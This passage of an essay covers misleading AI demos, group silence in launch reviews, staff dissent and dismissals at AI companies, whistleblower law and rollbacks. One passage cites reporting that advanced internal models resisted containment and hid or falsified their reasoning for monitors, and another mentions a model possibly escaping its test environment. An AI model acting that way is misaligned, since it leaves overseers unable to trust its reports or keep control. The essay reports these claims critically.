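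Microsoft had presented its own Bing chatbot the day before the Paris event, to a better reception. About a week later, the independent researcher Dmitri Brereton pointed out that Bing had got several figures wrong during the demo while summarising a financial report from the clothing company Gap. The audience had not noticed the mistakes. A language model's wrong answer usually looks as polished as a correct one, so an audience may mistake a failure for a success.

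In December 2023, Google published a video of its Gemini model apparently watching a man's hands and talking with him as he drew a duck and played games. In a note with the video, Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. Bloomberg then reported that there had been no live spoken conversation. Google had given the model written prompts and still images from the footage.

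In Google's Gemini video, the model seems to recognise rock, paper, scissors from a man's moving hand alone. Google's developer blog showed on the day of the launch that the model had received three pictures and a hint that the man was playing a game. Google said that the prompts and answers were real and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like.

A prototype film can be useful, but the audience thought it was watching a test. The best-of-ten calculation does not apply here, because Gemini had succeeded at an easier task than the one the video showed. People who read the blog could correct their impression, but far more people probably saw the video.

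### Siri between 2024 and 2026

Apple's experience with Siri shows how long a demo can commit a company. In June 2024, at its annual developer conference, Apple showed a version of the voice assistant that could find information in a user's messages and email and act across several apps. Apple's market value rose by $200 billion, according to *Today, Apple Fixed Siri* (pogueman, 2026). In September, Apple began advertising the features with the iPhone 16. In one advertisement, described by Information Age, the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of a man she once met at a café, and Siri answers immediately.

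On March 7, 2025, Apple postponed the Siri features, saying they would take "longer than we thought" and should arrive in the coming year (Axios, *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri*, 2025). Apple then withdrew the advertisement.

Willison (2025) quotes Bloomberg's report of a leaked internal meeting in which Robby Walker, who was in charge of Siri, told staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Under the same assumptions as before, software that reliable would pass a live five-task demo 13% to 33% of the time, but would have a 76% to 98% chance of producing at least one clean run in ten recordings. Nobody outside Apple knows how many takes its filmed presentation needed, or how reliable the software was in June 2024, but even an honest film could easily have hidden a failure rate of this size.

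In *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More* (Stern, 2025), Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, says the film showed "real working software". The software became unreliable when people went "off the beaten path", as they were bound to do because they can ask Siri anything. Staff discovered how unreliable it was when they began using it. Two months earlier, The Information, a technology news site, had reported that members of the Siri team had never seen working versions of the features. Both accounts could be true if only a small group had the prototype, but Federighi had an obvious reason to defend the film.

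Federighi told Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025) that Apple had "high confidence" in June 2024 that it could deliver by December, or by spring at the latest. The team spent months improving the first version, then concluded that its design could not reach the required quality and moved to a second version. A clean demo may have contributed to Apple's initial confidence, though the company has not said so.

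Apple's story is also evidence that a public promise does not force a company to launch. By March 2025, Apple had shown the features publicly and used them to sell phones for half a year, but it decided not to release them. Walker told his staff that competitors might have launched software in this state or worse. Apple's reputation for polish probably raised *H*, the loss from a wrong launch, as well as *D*.

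The promise led to a false-advertising lawsuit, which Apple agreed in May 2026 to settle for $250 million. The settlement covers roughly 37 million phones, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026), so the payment comes to less than $7 per phone. The plaintiffs' lawyers knew of no earlier case like it over a high-profile AI advertising campaign. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in July, according to MacDailyNews' *$250 million Siri delay settlement approved* (2026).

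Apple presented a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026. *Apple’s WWDC AI demos looked more real after $250M false ad settlement* (2026) reports that the demos were still recordings, but many showed a person using a phone in real time while a second camera filmed the response. This format makes it harder to pass off an animation as a product, but viewers still can't tell who chose the tasks or how many attempts failed.

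The test versions that Apple opened to developers and the public before the launch were a better check, because thousands of people could try their own tasks. Apple released Siri AI on September 14, in English only at first and still labelled a "beta", according to Gizmodo. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) found in early tests that Siri AI could answer complex questions. This time, Apple went from demo to release in three months.

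### When the product has to suit the show

A demo can also change what a team builds. Ladner, in *The Problem with Product Demos*, calls the demo a fiction that harms a product's design. A team can limit the harm by building the demo separately from the product. Wagner and Capucciati (1996), two designers at the software company SunSoft, describe in *Demo or Die* a demo they built primarily as a marketing tool rather than a product. A separate demo takes extra work, and it isn't an option when the audience wants to try the real product.

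The most serious case in which journalists have reported such an influence involves Uber's self-driving cars. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the findings of its crash investigation in November 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard or swerving, because the company worried about false alarms. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and inadequate safety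 culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

Within days of the crash, the New York Times reported that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was due to visit in April and that managers in Arizona wanted to give him a demo ride without glitches. In November 2018, Business Insider reported that a planning document allowed no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Business Insider's sources said that two days after the document, engineers announced they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency.

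The NTSB and Business Insider agree that Uber restricted emergency manoeuvres, but they explain it differently. Both explanations could be correct, since braking hard for a plastic bag endangers the drivers behind and makes the ride unpleasant. But the NTSB did not list the planned ride among the causes, and nobody has established that Uber would have kept the emergency braking if no ride had been planned.

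If the press reports are accurate, the ride gave engineers a reason to improve the demo by removing jolts, even if that made the car more dangerous. A passenger notices every needless jolt, but he almost certainly won't find out on a short trip whether the car would stop for someone crossing in the dark.

### What a live failure can reveal

Two live demos of Meta's smart glasses failed at the company's annual conference on September 17, 2025. A chef asked the glasses' AI assistant how to start making a sauce, and it answered as if he had already combined the ingredients. Later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried several times to answer a video call on a new model with a built-in display, but couldn't.

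People on stage blamed the Wi-Fi, but Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different explanation on Instagram. When the chef said the words that start the assistant, it started on every pair of the glasses in the building. Meta had directed all that traffic to a development server, which was overwhelmed. The rehearsal had gone well because far fewer people were wearing the glasses. The failed call was due to a bug that Bosworth said nobody had seen before, in which the display had gone to sleep at the moment the call arrived. He called the episode a failure of the demo, not of the product.

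That seems fair for the sauce demo, since customers would not be using a development server, though a phrase that wakes every device in a crowded room could annoy people elsewhere. It is less convincing for the call, because the same bug could have affected a customer. Meta said it had fixed the bug.

The failures are also weaker evidence about the glasses' overall quality than they might seem. In the earlier example, the system that succeeds at 90% of tasks fails a live five-task demo 41% of the time, and the 70% system fails it 83% of the time, so the worse system is only about twice as likely to fail. If audiences treat every live failure as proof of a bad product, companies will switch to recordings, from which the public learns even less.

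The bug supports the case for holding demos. Separate teams can each report that their part works even though nobody has tried the glasses, wristband, phone and servers together. A demo forces the teams to test everything together by a certain date, and somebody in the room will notice if the result is wrong.

A demo can also reveal a fault that is hard to see in reports. At a televised hearing on the Challenger accident in February 1986, Richard Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp and put it into a glass of ice water. When he released the clamp, the cold rubber did not spring back. Boisjoly and his colleagues had tried to explain much the same thing by telephone with 13 charts. Feynman admitted in his memoirs that he had "cheated" by trying the experiment beforehand.

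Feynman's rehearsal did little harm, because cold rubber behaves much the same each time and anyone with a clamp and some ice could check the result. He was also making a narrow claim about a material. A company that shows an AI assistant booking one trip suggests that it can book most trips, but the assistant might fail to book even the same trip the next day.

### How to make a demo informative

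A demo of an AI system is much better evidence if outsiders choose the tasks, the presenters haven't rehearsed them, and somebody counts the failures. Using unrehearsed tasks chosen by outsiders keeps the company from steering around known weaknesses. Counting the failures can change which system the evidence favours. In the example with ten recordings, showing only the best favoured the 90% system over the 70% system by 1.2 to 1. Disclosing that six of the ten were clean would raise that ratio to about 110 to 1, while disclosing that only two were clean would favour the 70% system by more than 20 to 1.

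Google DeepMind's match between its program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 met these conditions unusually well. Eckel and colleagues describe it as a demonstration in the form of a competition. Lee chose his own moves and was trying to expose the program's weaknesses, and the organisers had fixed the number of games at five. The games were public, and AlphaGo won four and lost one. The match was strong evidence of how well AlphaGo played Go, but it could not show how well similar software would do at anything else.

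Few products have an opponent like Lee, and outsiders who want to embarrass a company may choose trick questions that ordinary users would never ask. A fair sample of ordinary requests would bore an audience, but a launch group can test without one. It could ask staff from another department, or a few customers, to bring tasks from their own work, and agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. Someone who knows the subject should check the answers, or the group may miss errors, as Bing's audience did.

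## Why doubts go unspoken in launch reviews

A tester who finds a fault may not mention it in a launch review. She may keep quiet because everyone else seems sure and she doesn't want to stand out. The discussion may never get to a fact that only she knows. She may worry about her job, or think that speaking up would change nothing. Or she may hear two colleagues say "go" and reasonably conclude that she is wrong.

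These causes of silence all look the same from the outside, because in each case nobody objects. When most people arrive expecting to launch, each cause also makes the group's estimate of *p* too low. But a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, a promise never to punish anyone for speaking won't help a reviewer who believes that the others know better.

### Agreeing with a unanimous group

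In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people in groups to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who did the task alone almost never made a mistake. Only one person in each group was a real participant. The others were actors, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn came. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), Asch reported that his 123 participants repeated the wrong answer about 37% of the time, and around three quarters of them did so at least once.

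When one actor gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many mistakes. They also made far fewer when they could write their answers down. Many had evidently seen the right answer but did not want to be the only one to say it.

People still behave in much the same way. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 participants in *The Power of Social Influence* (2023) and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when participants could earn money for being right.

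It is hard to say how much of Asch's findings carries over to a launch review. His participants could see the right answer, and nothing depended on it. A reviewer usually can't be certain and has to work with the same people the next day, so she may be more inclined to go along. But her employer pays her to judge, and even Asch's participants contradicted a unanimous group nearly two thirds of the time. His finding that people conform less when they have an ally is probably the most useful one for launches, since two uneasy testers may each stay silent because neither knows the other is uneasy.

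### Facts that only one person knows

A group can overlook information its members have, even if none of them is shy. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full information. When every member had read all of it, 83% of the groups chose him. In other groups, each member read about only some of his strengths. The four students together still had all the information, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose him.

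Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Chance alone explains part of why the group spends most of the meeting on what everybody had already read. Suppose each of seven reviewers has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows. A fact that all seven know then has a 92% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁷), while a fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that discussed more of the unshared facts made better decisions. Meeting by computer instead of in person made no difference, so moving a launch review to a video call probably won't help by itself.

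Mentioning a fact does not always change people's minds. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm*, found that people who had formed a preference from their own share of the facts often kept it after they received all the others. They gave more weight to information that supported their first choice. Reviewers who have spent months preparing for a launch may likewise have formed a preference before the review.

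The researchers in these experiments choose the facts so that the ones everyone shares point to the wrong answer. In most real reviews the shared facts probably point the right way, so the eightfold difference is little guide to how often companies make the wrong decision. But large organisations do split up knowledge in this way, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Fear and futility

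In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken theorized that employees learn from experience whether raising problems is safe and worthwhile. If managers dislike bad news, staff stop bringing it, and the managers then take the quiet as a sign that all is well. Morrison, Milliken and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees from several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Thirty-four remembered keeping an important concern from their boss at least once.

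The most common reason for staying silent was the fear of being seen as a complainer or troublemaker. Fear of punishment and the belief that speaking up would be useless were about equally common. Futility deserves more attention than it usually gets, because even people who are treated kindly when they object can stop objecting if they learn that it makes no difference. Boisjoly and Thompson stopped arguing the night before the Challenger launch because they felt nobody was listening.

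Even a reviewer who isn't especially timid has a stronger incentive to stay quiet than to object. If she objects and is wrong, she has delayed her colleagues' work and everyone knows she is to blame. If she stays quiet and the system fails, users bear most of the harm and the whole group shares the blame.

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Amy Edmondson surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company and measured psychological safety, the shared belief that members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake. Teams with more of it were more likely to discuss errors and ask for help. The study can't show whether the safety or the openness came first, since discussing errors without bad consequences would also make people feel safe.

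In an earlier study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected the best-led hospital units to report the fewest medication errors. They reported more, apparently because nurses there were less afraid to mention them. The study covered only eight units, so the result is only suggestive, but it should make a manager running a launch review wary of taking an empty list of concerns as good news.

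The closest evidence to AI launches comes from ordinary software projects. In *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007), Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace asked project managers how they reported progress to their superiors. By the managers' own account, 60% of reports were biased, and the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, which implies that roughly 40% of reports were too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. People seldom exaggerate their own dishonesty, so the real share of biased reports could well be higher.

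The more people a warning has to pass through, the more likely it is to get lost. If each of three managers passes on bad news 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 51% of the time (0.8³). This can happen without cowardice or dishonesty, since each manager may simply think that the problem is nearly solved and not worth the director's time.

### Copying people who spoke earlier

Reviewers can also reason their way out of a correct impression. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, 1992) models how this happens when people face the same choice one after another and can see what earlier people chose, much like reviewers when a chair goes round the table asking for verdicts.

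Suppose seven reviewers speak in turn. Each has a private impression of whether the system is ready, and the impression is right 70% of the time. Each hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them, and gives the verdict more likely to be correct given everything she knows. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she chooses at random.

The first reviewer has only her own impression to go on, so she reports it. If the second reviewer has the same impression, he agrees with her. If he has the opposite one, the two impressions cancel out and his choice is effectively random.

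| First two verdicts | Calculation | Probability | What the third reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) | 59.5% | Agrees, whatever her own impression |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) | 19.5% | Agrees, whatever her own impression |
| One of each | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 21% | Reports her own impression |

If the first two reviewers agree, the third should join them even when her own impression is the opposite. The first verdict is exactly as informative as her impression, so the two cancel out. The second adds a little more evidence on the same side, because the second reviewer is more likely to have agreed out of conviction than because of a coin toss. Since the third reviewer would join them either way, the others can't learn from her verdict what she thought. The fourth reviewer and everyone after him are therefore in the same position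 she was. Economists call this an informational cascade.

If the first two reviewers disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third starts afresh. Eventually a pair agrees, and the chance that they agree on the wrong answer is 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. If all seven had written down their verdicts before anyone spoke, the majority would have been wrong about 13% of the time. The reviewers are equally competent in both cases, but when they speak in turn, the group doesn't use most of what they know.

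Copying also makes agreement look much stronger than it is. Seven independent "go" verdicts would leave about a 0.3% chance that the system isn't ready, but if reviewers give their verdicts in turn, the chance is about 25%, because only the first two contain any information. The minutes of the two meetings would look identical, but a group that launches only if that chance is below 5% should launch in the first case and wait in the second.

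These figures rest on several assumptions: before the meeting, the system is as likely to be ready as not; the reviewers are equally good judges and know it; they make mistakes independently; and they say only "go" or "no go". Real reviewers look at the same test results, so they tend to make the same mistakes, which would push the majority's error rate above 13%. They also usually give reasons. If the third reviewer said "I had doubts, but you two seem happy with it", the cascade would probably stop there.

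The "go" poll in spaceflight is less vulnerable to conformity than it looks, because each controller answers for a different part of the mission. A controller judging the weather learns little from a colleague's view of the engines. People are more likely to follow each other when they all answer the same general question, such as whether a chatbot is good enough.

People do copy each other in laboratory tests, though less than the model predicts. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had students guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which they were possible. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) and found that participants typically went against their own information only when it was at least twice as likely to be wrong as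 right. This cost them money, but it is useful to a group, because a reviewer who trusts her own impression too much still shares it with the others.

### How well groupthink has held up

The best-known theory of bad group decisions combines several of these processes. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis studied failures of American foreign policy such as the Bay of Pigs, the 1961 invasion of Cuba. He thought close-knit groups can want agreement so badly that they stop examining their plans, especially when they are under stress, cut off from outsiders, and led by someone who has made his preference known. Members censor themselves and take one another's silence for consent. They pressure anyone who expresses doubts, and some shield the leader from unwelcome information.

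Groupthink is easy to recognise, which may be why the word caught on, but the evidence for Janis's theory as a whole is thin. Won-Woo Park's 1990 review found only 16 published empirical studies, and they only partly supported Janis's hypotheses. In *Assessing Political Group Dynamics*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had historical accounts of political decisions rated on a standard scale. Faults in how a group was organised and how it worked were associated with symptoms of groupthink. Closeness and stress, which Janis considered important causes, did not predict those symptoms.

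Janis also began with fiascos and looked for what the groups had in common, but a group that quickly reached a good decision without argument would have shown many of the same symptoms. He compared the fiascos with successes such as the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, but he already knew how each decision had turned out. The factors that have held up in testing, such as who speaks first and whether outsiders attend, are also the ones a company can most easily change in a launch review, whereas it can't do much about how well its staff get on.

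### What responsible-AI staff report

None of this research took place inside an AI company. The closest study is *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), for which Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people, at 19 organisations, whose job is to raise ethical concerns about AI products. Many said their employers acted on such concerns mainly after bad publicity and did little to reward the work.

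Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The interviewees struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches. Ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics managers used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships staff relied on. These conditions made raising a concern a personal risk, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. Raising concerns was also not part of the process, so it depended on someone being willing to annoy colleagues.

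Ordinary engineers had similar trouble. David Widder and colleagues (2023) collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees for *It's About Power*. Some couldn't risk pushing hard, for instance because they needed the income, and even those in a fairly strong position often couldn't get their concerns resolved.

These studies are dated, because the interviews took place before AI companies had anything like their present size or money. Newer work is less direct. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition can weaken the influence of ethics reviews even when they remain in place on paper. Reviewers may have only an advisory role or too little time, or so many departments may share responsibility that no one is accountable. This sounds plausible, and OpenAI's advisory group can't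 stop a launch. But Frimpong worked from company documents and public reports, and chose companies already known for such disputes, so the comparison can't show how common the problem is.

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines why organisations abandon AI systems. It sorts the reasons given in the literature into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from people affected (including resistance by employees), technical difficulties, organisational priorities, lack of resources, and legal worries. It also draws on cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners, and finds that organisations often stop for reasons unrelated to ethics.

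Chappidi and Singh describe a pattern in which cost and performance can stop a project but ethics seldom does. This may affect how people present their doubts. An engineer who has noticed the pattern has good reason to say that a model is unreliable rather than that it might hurt someone, so the group hears a slightly different doubt from the one she has. This is a guess based on the pattern, and nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

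All the interview studies rely on people who work on responsible AI and agreed to talk to a researcher about it. These people may be more frustrated than their colleagues, and they describe meetings from memory. Recordings of 50 launch reviews would be better evidence than more interviews, but no company is known to have let a researcher make them.

### Staff worries in November 2026

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them.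 Some sources expected a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety or had lost touch with how serious the risks were. In response, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

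Mills's report is good evidence that some people who know the models have such doubts, but it doesn't establish what share of the staff have them. Her two dozen anonymous sources are not a representative sample of the thousands of people who work at these companies. Reporters hear mostly from people who want to talk, and some of her sources were outside the companies. Readers also can't tell which sources had seen the tests and which had only heard about them.

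The report is also weaker evidence of silence than it first appears. Mills describes a debate inside both companies about whether to release future models or even train them, so people were evidently voicing their doubts to colleagues. They feared that doing so would make no difference, which is closer to the futility in Milliken's interviews than to the conformity in Asch's experiments. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring also spoke up, and the reply they received was about the release date.

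Some dissent is public. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 about slowing the development of the most advanced systems. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that he would testify before the New York City Council, and *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him.

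But joining a thousand others in signing a letter about the whole industry is easier than telling six colleagues that their model isn't ready. By September, Anthropic's chief executive had himself called for a slower pace, so an employee who said the same risked little. Public dissent of this kind shows that people at AI companies can speak about danger in general, but there is far less evidence on whether they speak up about a particular launch.

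### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

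A week later the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that they had kept to the norms of the time, and that the company was still working out its policies because the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent. They denied leaking information to the press. They worried that the dismissals and the rumours that followed had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

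The fired safety team members gave different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak said the company told him, without giving details or putting it in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

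Wang's case involved an executive's email, which she could access for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but that the department had not done so. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and, according to the letter, reported it to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI disputes all this. It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators inside the company.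 OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

An outsider can't settle which account is right. The two are partly compatible, since talking to METR could have been Korbak's job while some particular message broke a rule. According to the letter, OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along, which would explain how a careful person could break a rule, and also how the company could come to believe that he had. Without the details, an outsider can safely conclude only that three people who dealt with sensitive safety matters lost their jobs for reasons that they and their employer describe differently.

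The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. An employee deciding whether to raise a doubt knows only that colleagues who worked closely with outside evaluators are gone and that nobody has explained exactly what they did. If she can't tell what is allowed, she will probably avoid anything that might not be. The evidence that this has happened at OpenAI is second-hand, because it comes from the three researchers, who had left and were in dispute with the company. They also wrote that until that week staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and were encouraged to consult independent organisations. This part of the letter is quite believable, because people with a grievance had little reason to praise the company.

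In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a case from January 2026 in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that the remaining staff draw their own conclusions.

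### What the law protects

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares when he left his job as a researcher at OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and releasing a dangerous model might not be illegal.

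California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. A danger counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The act protects only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that lawmakers narrowed in late amendments, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a problem therefore has less protection under the act than a colleague whose job is to look for one.

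Of the states that Sayidali and colleagues mention, only New York has a general whistleblower law that does not require an employee to identify a legal violation. In September 2026, the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through an online portal, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). The state's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents quickly. In the European Union, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

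No American federal law deals specifically with people who work in AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect someone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. In mid-October the National Whistleblower Center, a campaign group, was still calling on Congress to pass the act.

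Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, apply the existing rules to the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who saw beforehand that a model might escape from its test environment and told a government body. The proposed act would help in such a case, because the employee could describe a specific danger.

Whistleblower laws would help much less with the doubts that matter in most launch reviews than with grave warnings. A tester who thinks a chatbot's tone has changed for the worse has no substantial and specific danger to report, and the harm from the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was far below California's threshold of 50 casualties. These laws also take effect only after an employer has punished someone. They can make it safer to take a grave warning to the authorities, but they don't stop the third reviewer in a meeting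 from copying the first two, which can happen even under a manager who has never punished anyone.

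## Launches withdrawn and launches cancelled

When nobody raises a doubt before a launch, users often find the fault afterwards, and the company can then withdraw the system. Jeff Bezos argued in his 2015 letter to Amazon shareholders that companies should make reversible decisions ("two-way doors") quickly and in small groups, and keep slow deliberation for irreversible ones ("one-way doors"). Most AI launches look reversible, but a launch group can easily assume this without checking.

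### How a rollback changes the decision

A rollback lowers *H*, the loss from a wrong launch. In the earlier example, with *H* at 19 and *D* at 1, the cut-off was 5%. If staff can restore the old version before most of the harm occurs, *H* might fall to 4. The cut-off is then 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. A group that puts *p* at 10% should therefore launch only if it can roll back.

This works only if somebody notices the fault in time. If the chance of that is 60%, the average loss from a wrong launch is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 19 = 10. The cut-off falls to 9.1%, so the same group should now wait.

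Staff who expect to be able to roll back may also test less, because a mistake seems less harmful. If they drop enough tests for *p* to rise from 10% to 25%, the group should wait even if the rollback is perfectly reliable. Launching would mean counting the rollback twice, as a reason both to accept more doubt and to do less to reduce it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens at AI companies.

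A staged release makes better use of the ability to withdraw a version because it also produces evidence. In the earlier example, a fault occurs in one out of 10,000 conversations on a service with a million a day. If the developer gives the new version to 1% of users, the fault has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. About three conversations will have gone wrong by then, compared with 300 in a full release. But somebody still has to recognise the fault, and the users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 mostly liked its flattery.

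### What a rollback cannot undo

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, with a public demo. Users soon posted false but authoritative-sounding articles they had generated with it. Meta closed the demo within three days but left the model's weights available to researchers, so anyone who had them could still generate such text.

A rollback can't retrieve leaked data either. In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots so that users can search them later. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont showed that an early version stored their text in an unencrypted database, which malicious software could copy. If Microsoft had released that version and then withdrawn it, thieves would have kept any data they had already taken. Microsoft instead postponed Recall five days before the release date and spent another ten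 months working on it.

Some harm is done as soon as a system produces its output. In late December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made it easier to edit pictures with its chatbot Grok on the social network X, and users told Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying users in January 2026 and later said it had blocked such edits of real people, but neither step could recall the copies already made.

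Users may also become attached to a system, so that withdrawing it harms them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some people had come to rely on the older model for work or company, and their protests led OpenAI to promise, a day later, that it would restore the model for paying users. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company would give plenty of notice if it ever retired GPT-4o. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

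### Eight reversals compared

The table includes one launch that Microsoft stopped shortly before release. It also includes OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, counted as a launch decision because it was part of the GPT-5 release.

| What launched | Known reviews and warnings | Time to reversal | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, March 2016 | Microsoft reported user studies and stress tests | About 16 hours | Microsoft took Tay offline for good |
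| Meta's Galactica demo, November 2022 | Meta warned that the model could make things up; internal review unknown | Within three days | Demo closed, weights still available |
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Unknown | Three weeks | Returned six months later with a newer image model |
| Microsoft Recall, announced May 2024 | Security researchers objected and the UK's privacy regulator made enquiries | Stopped before release | Off by default, with encryption and an identity check |
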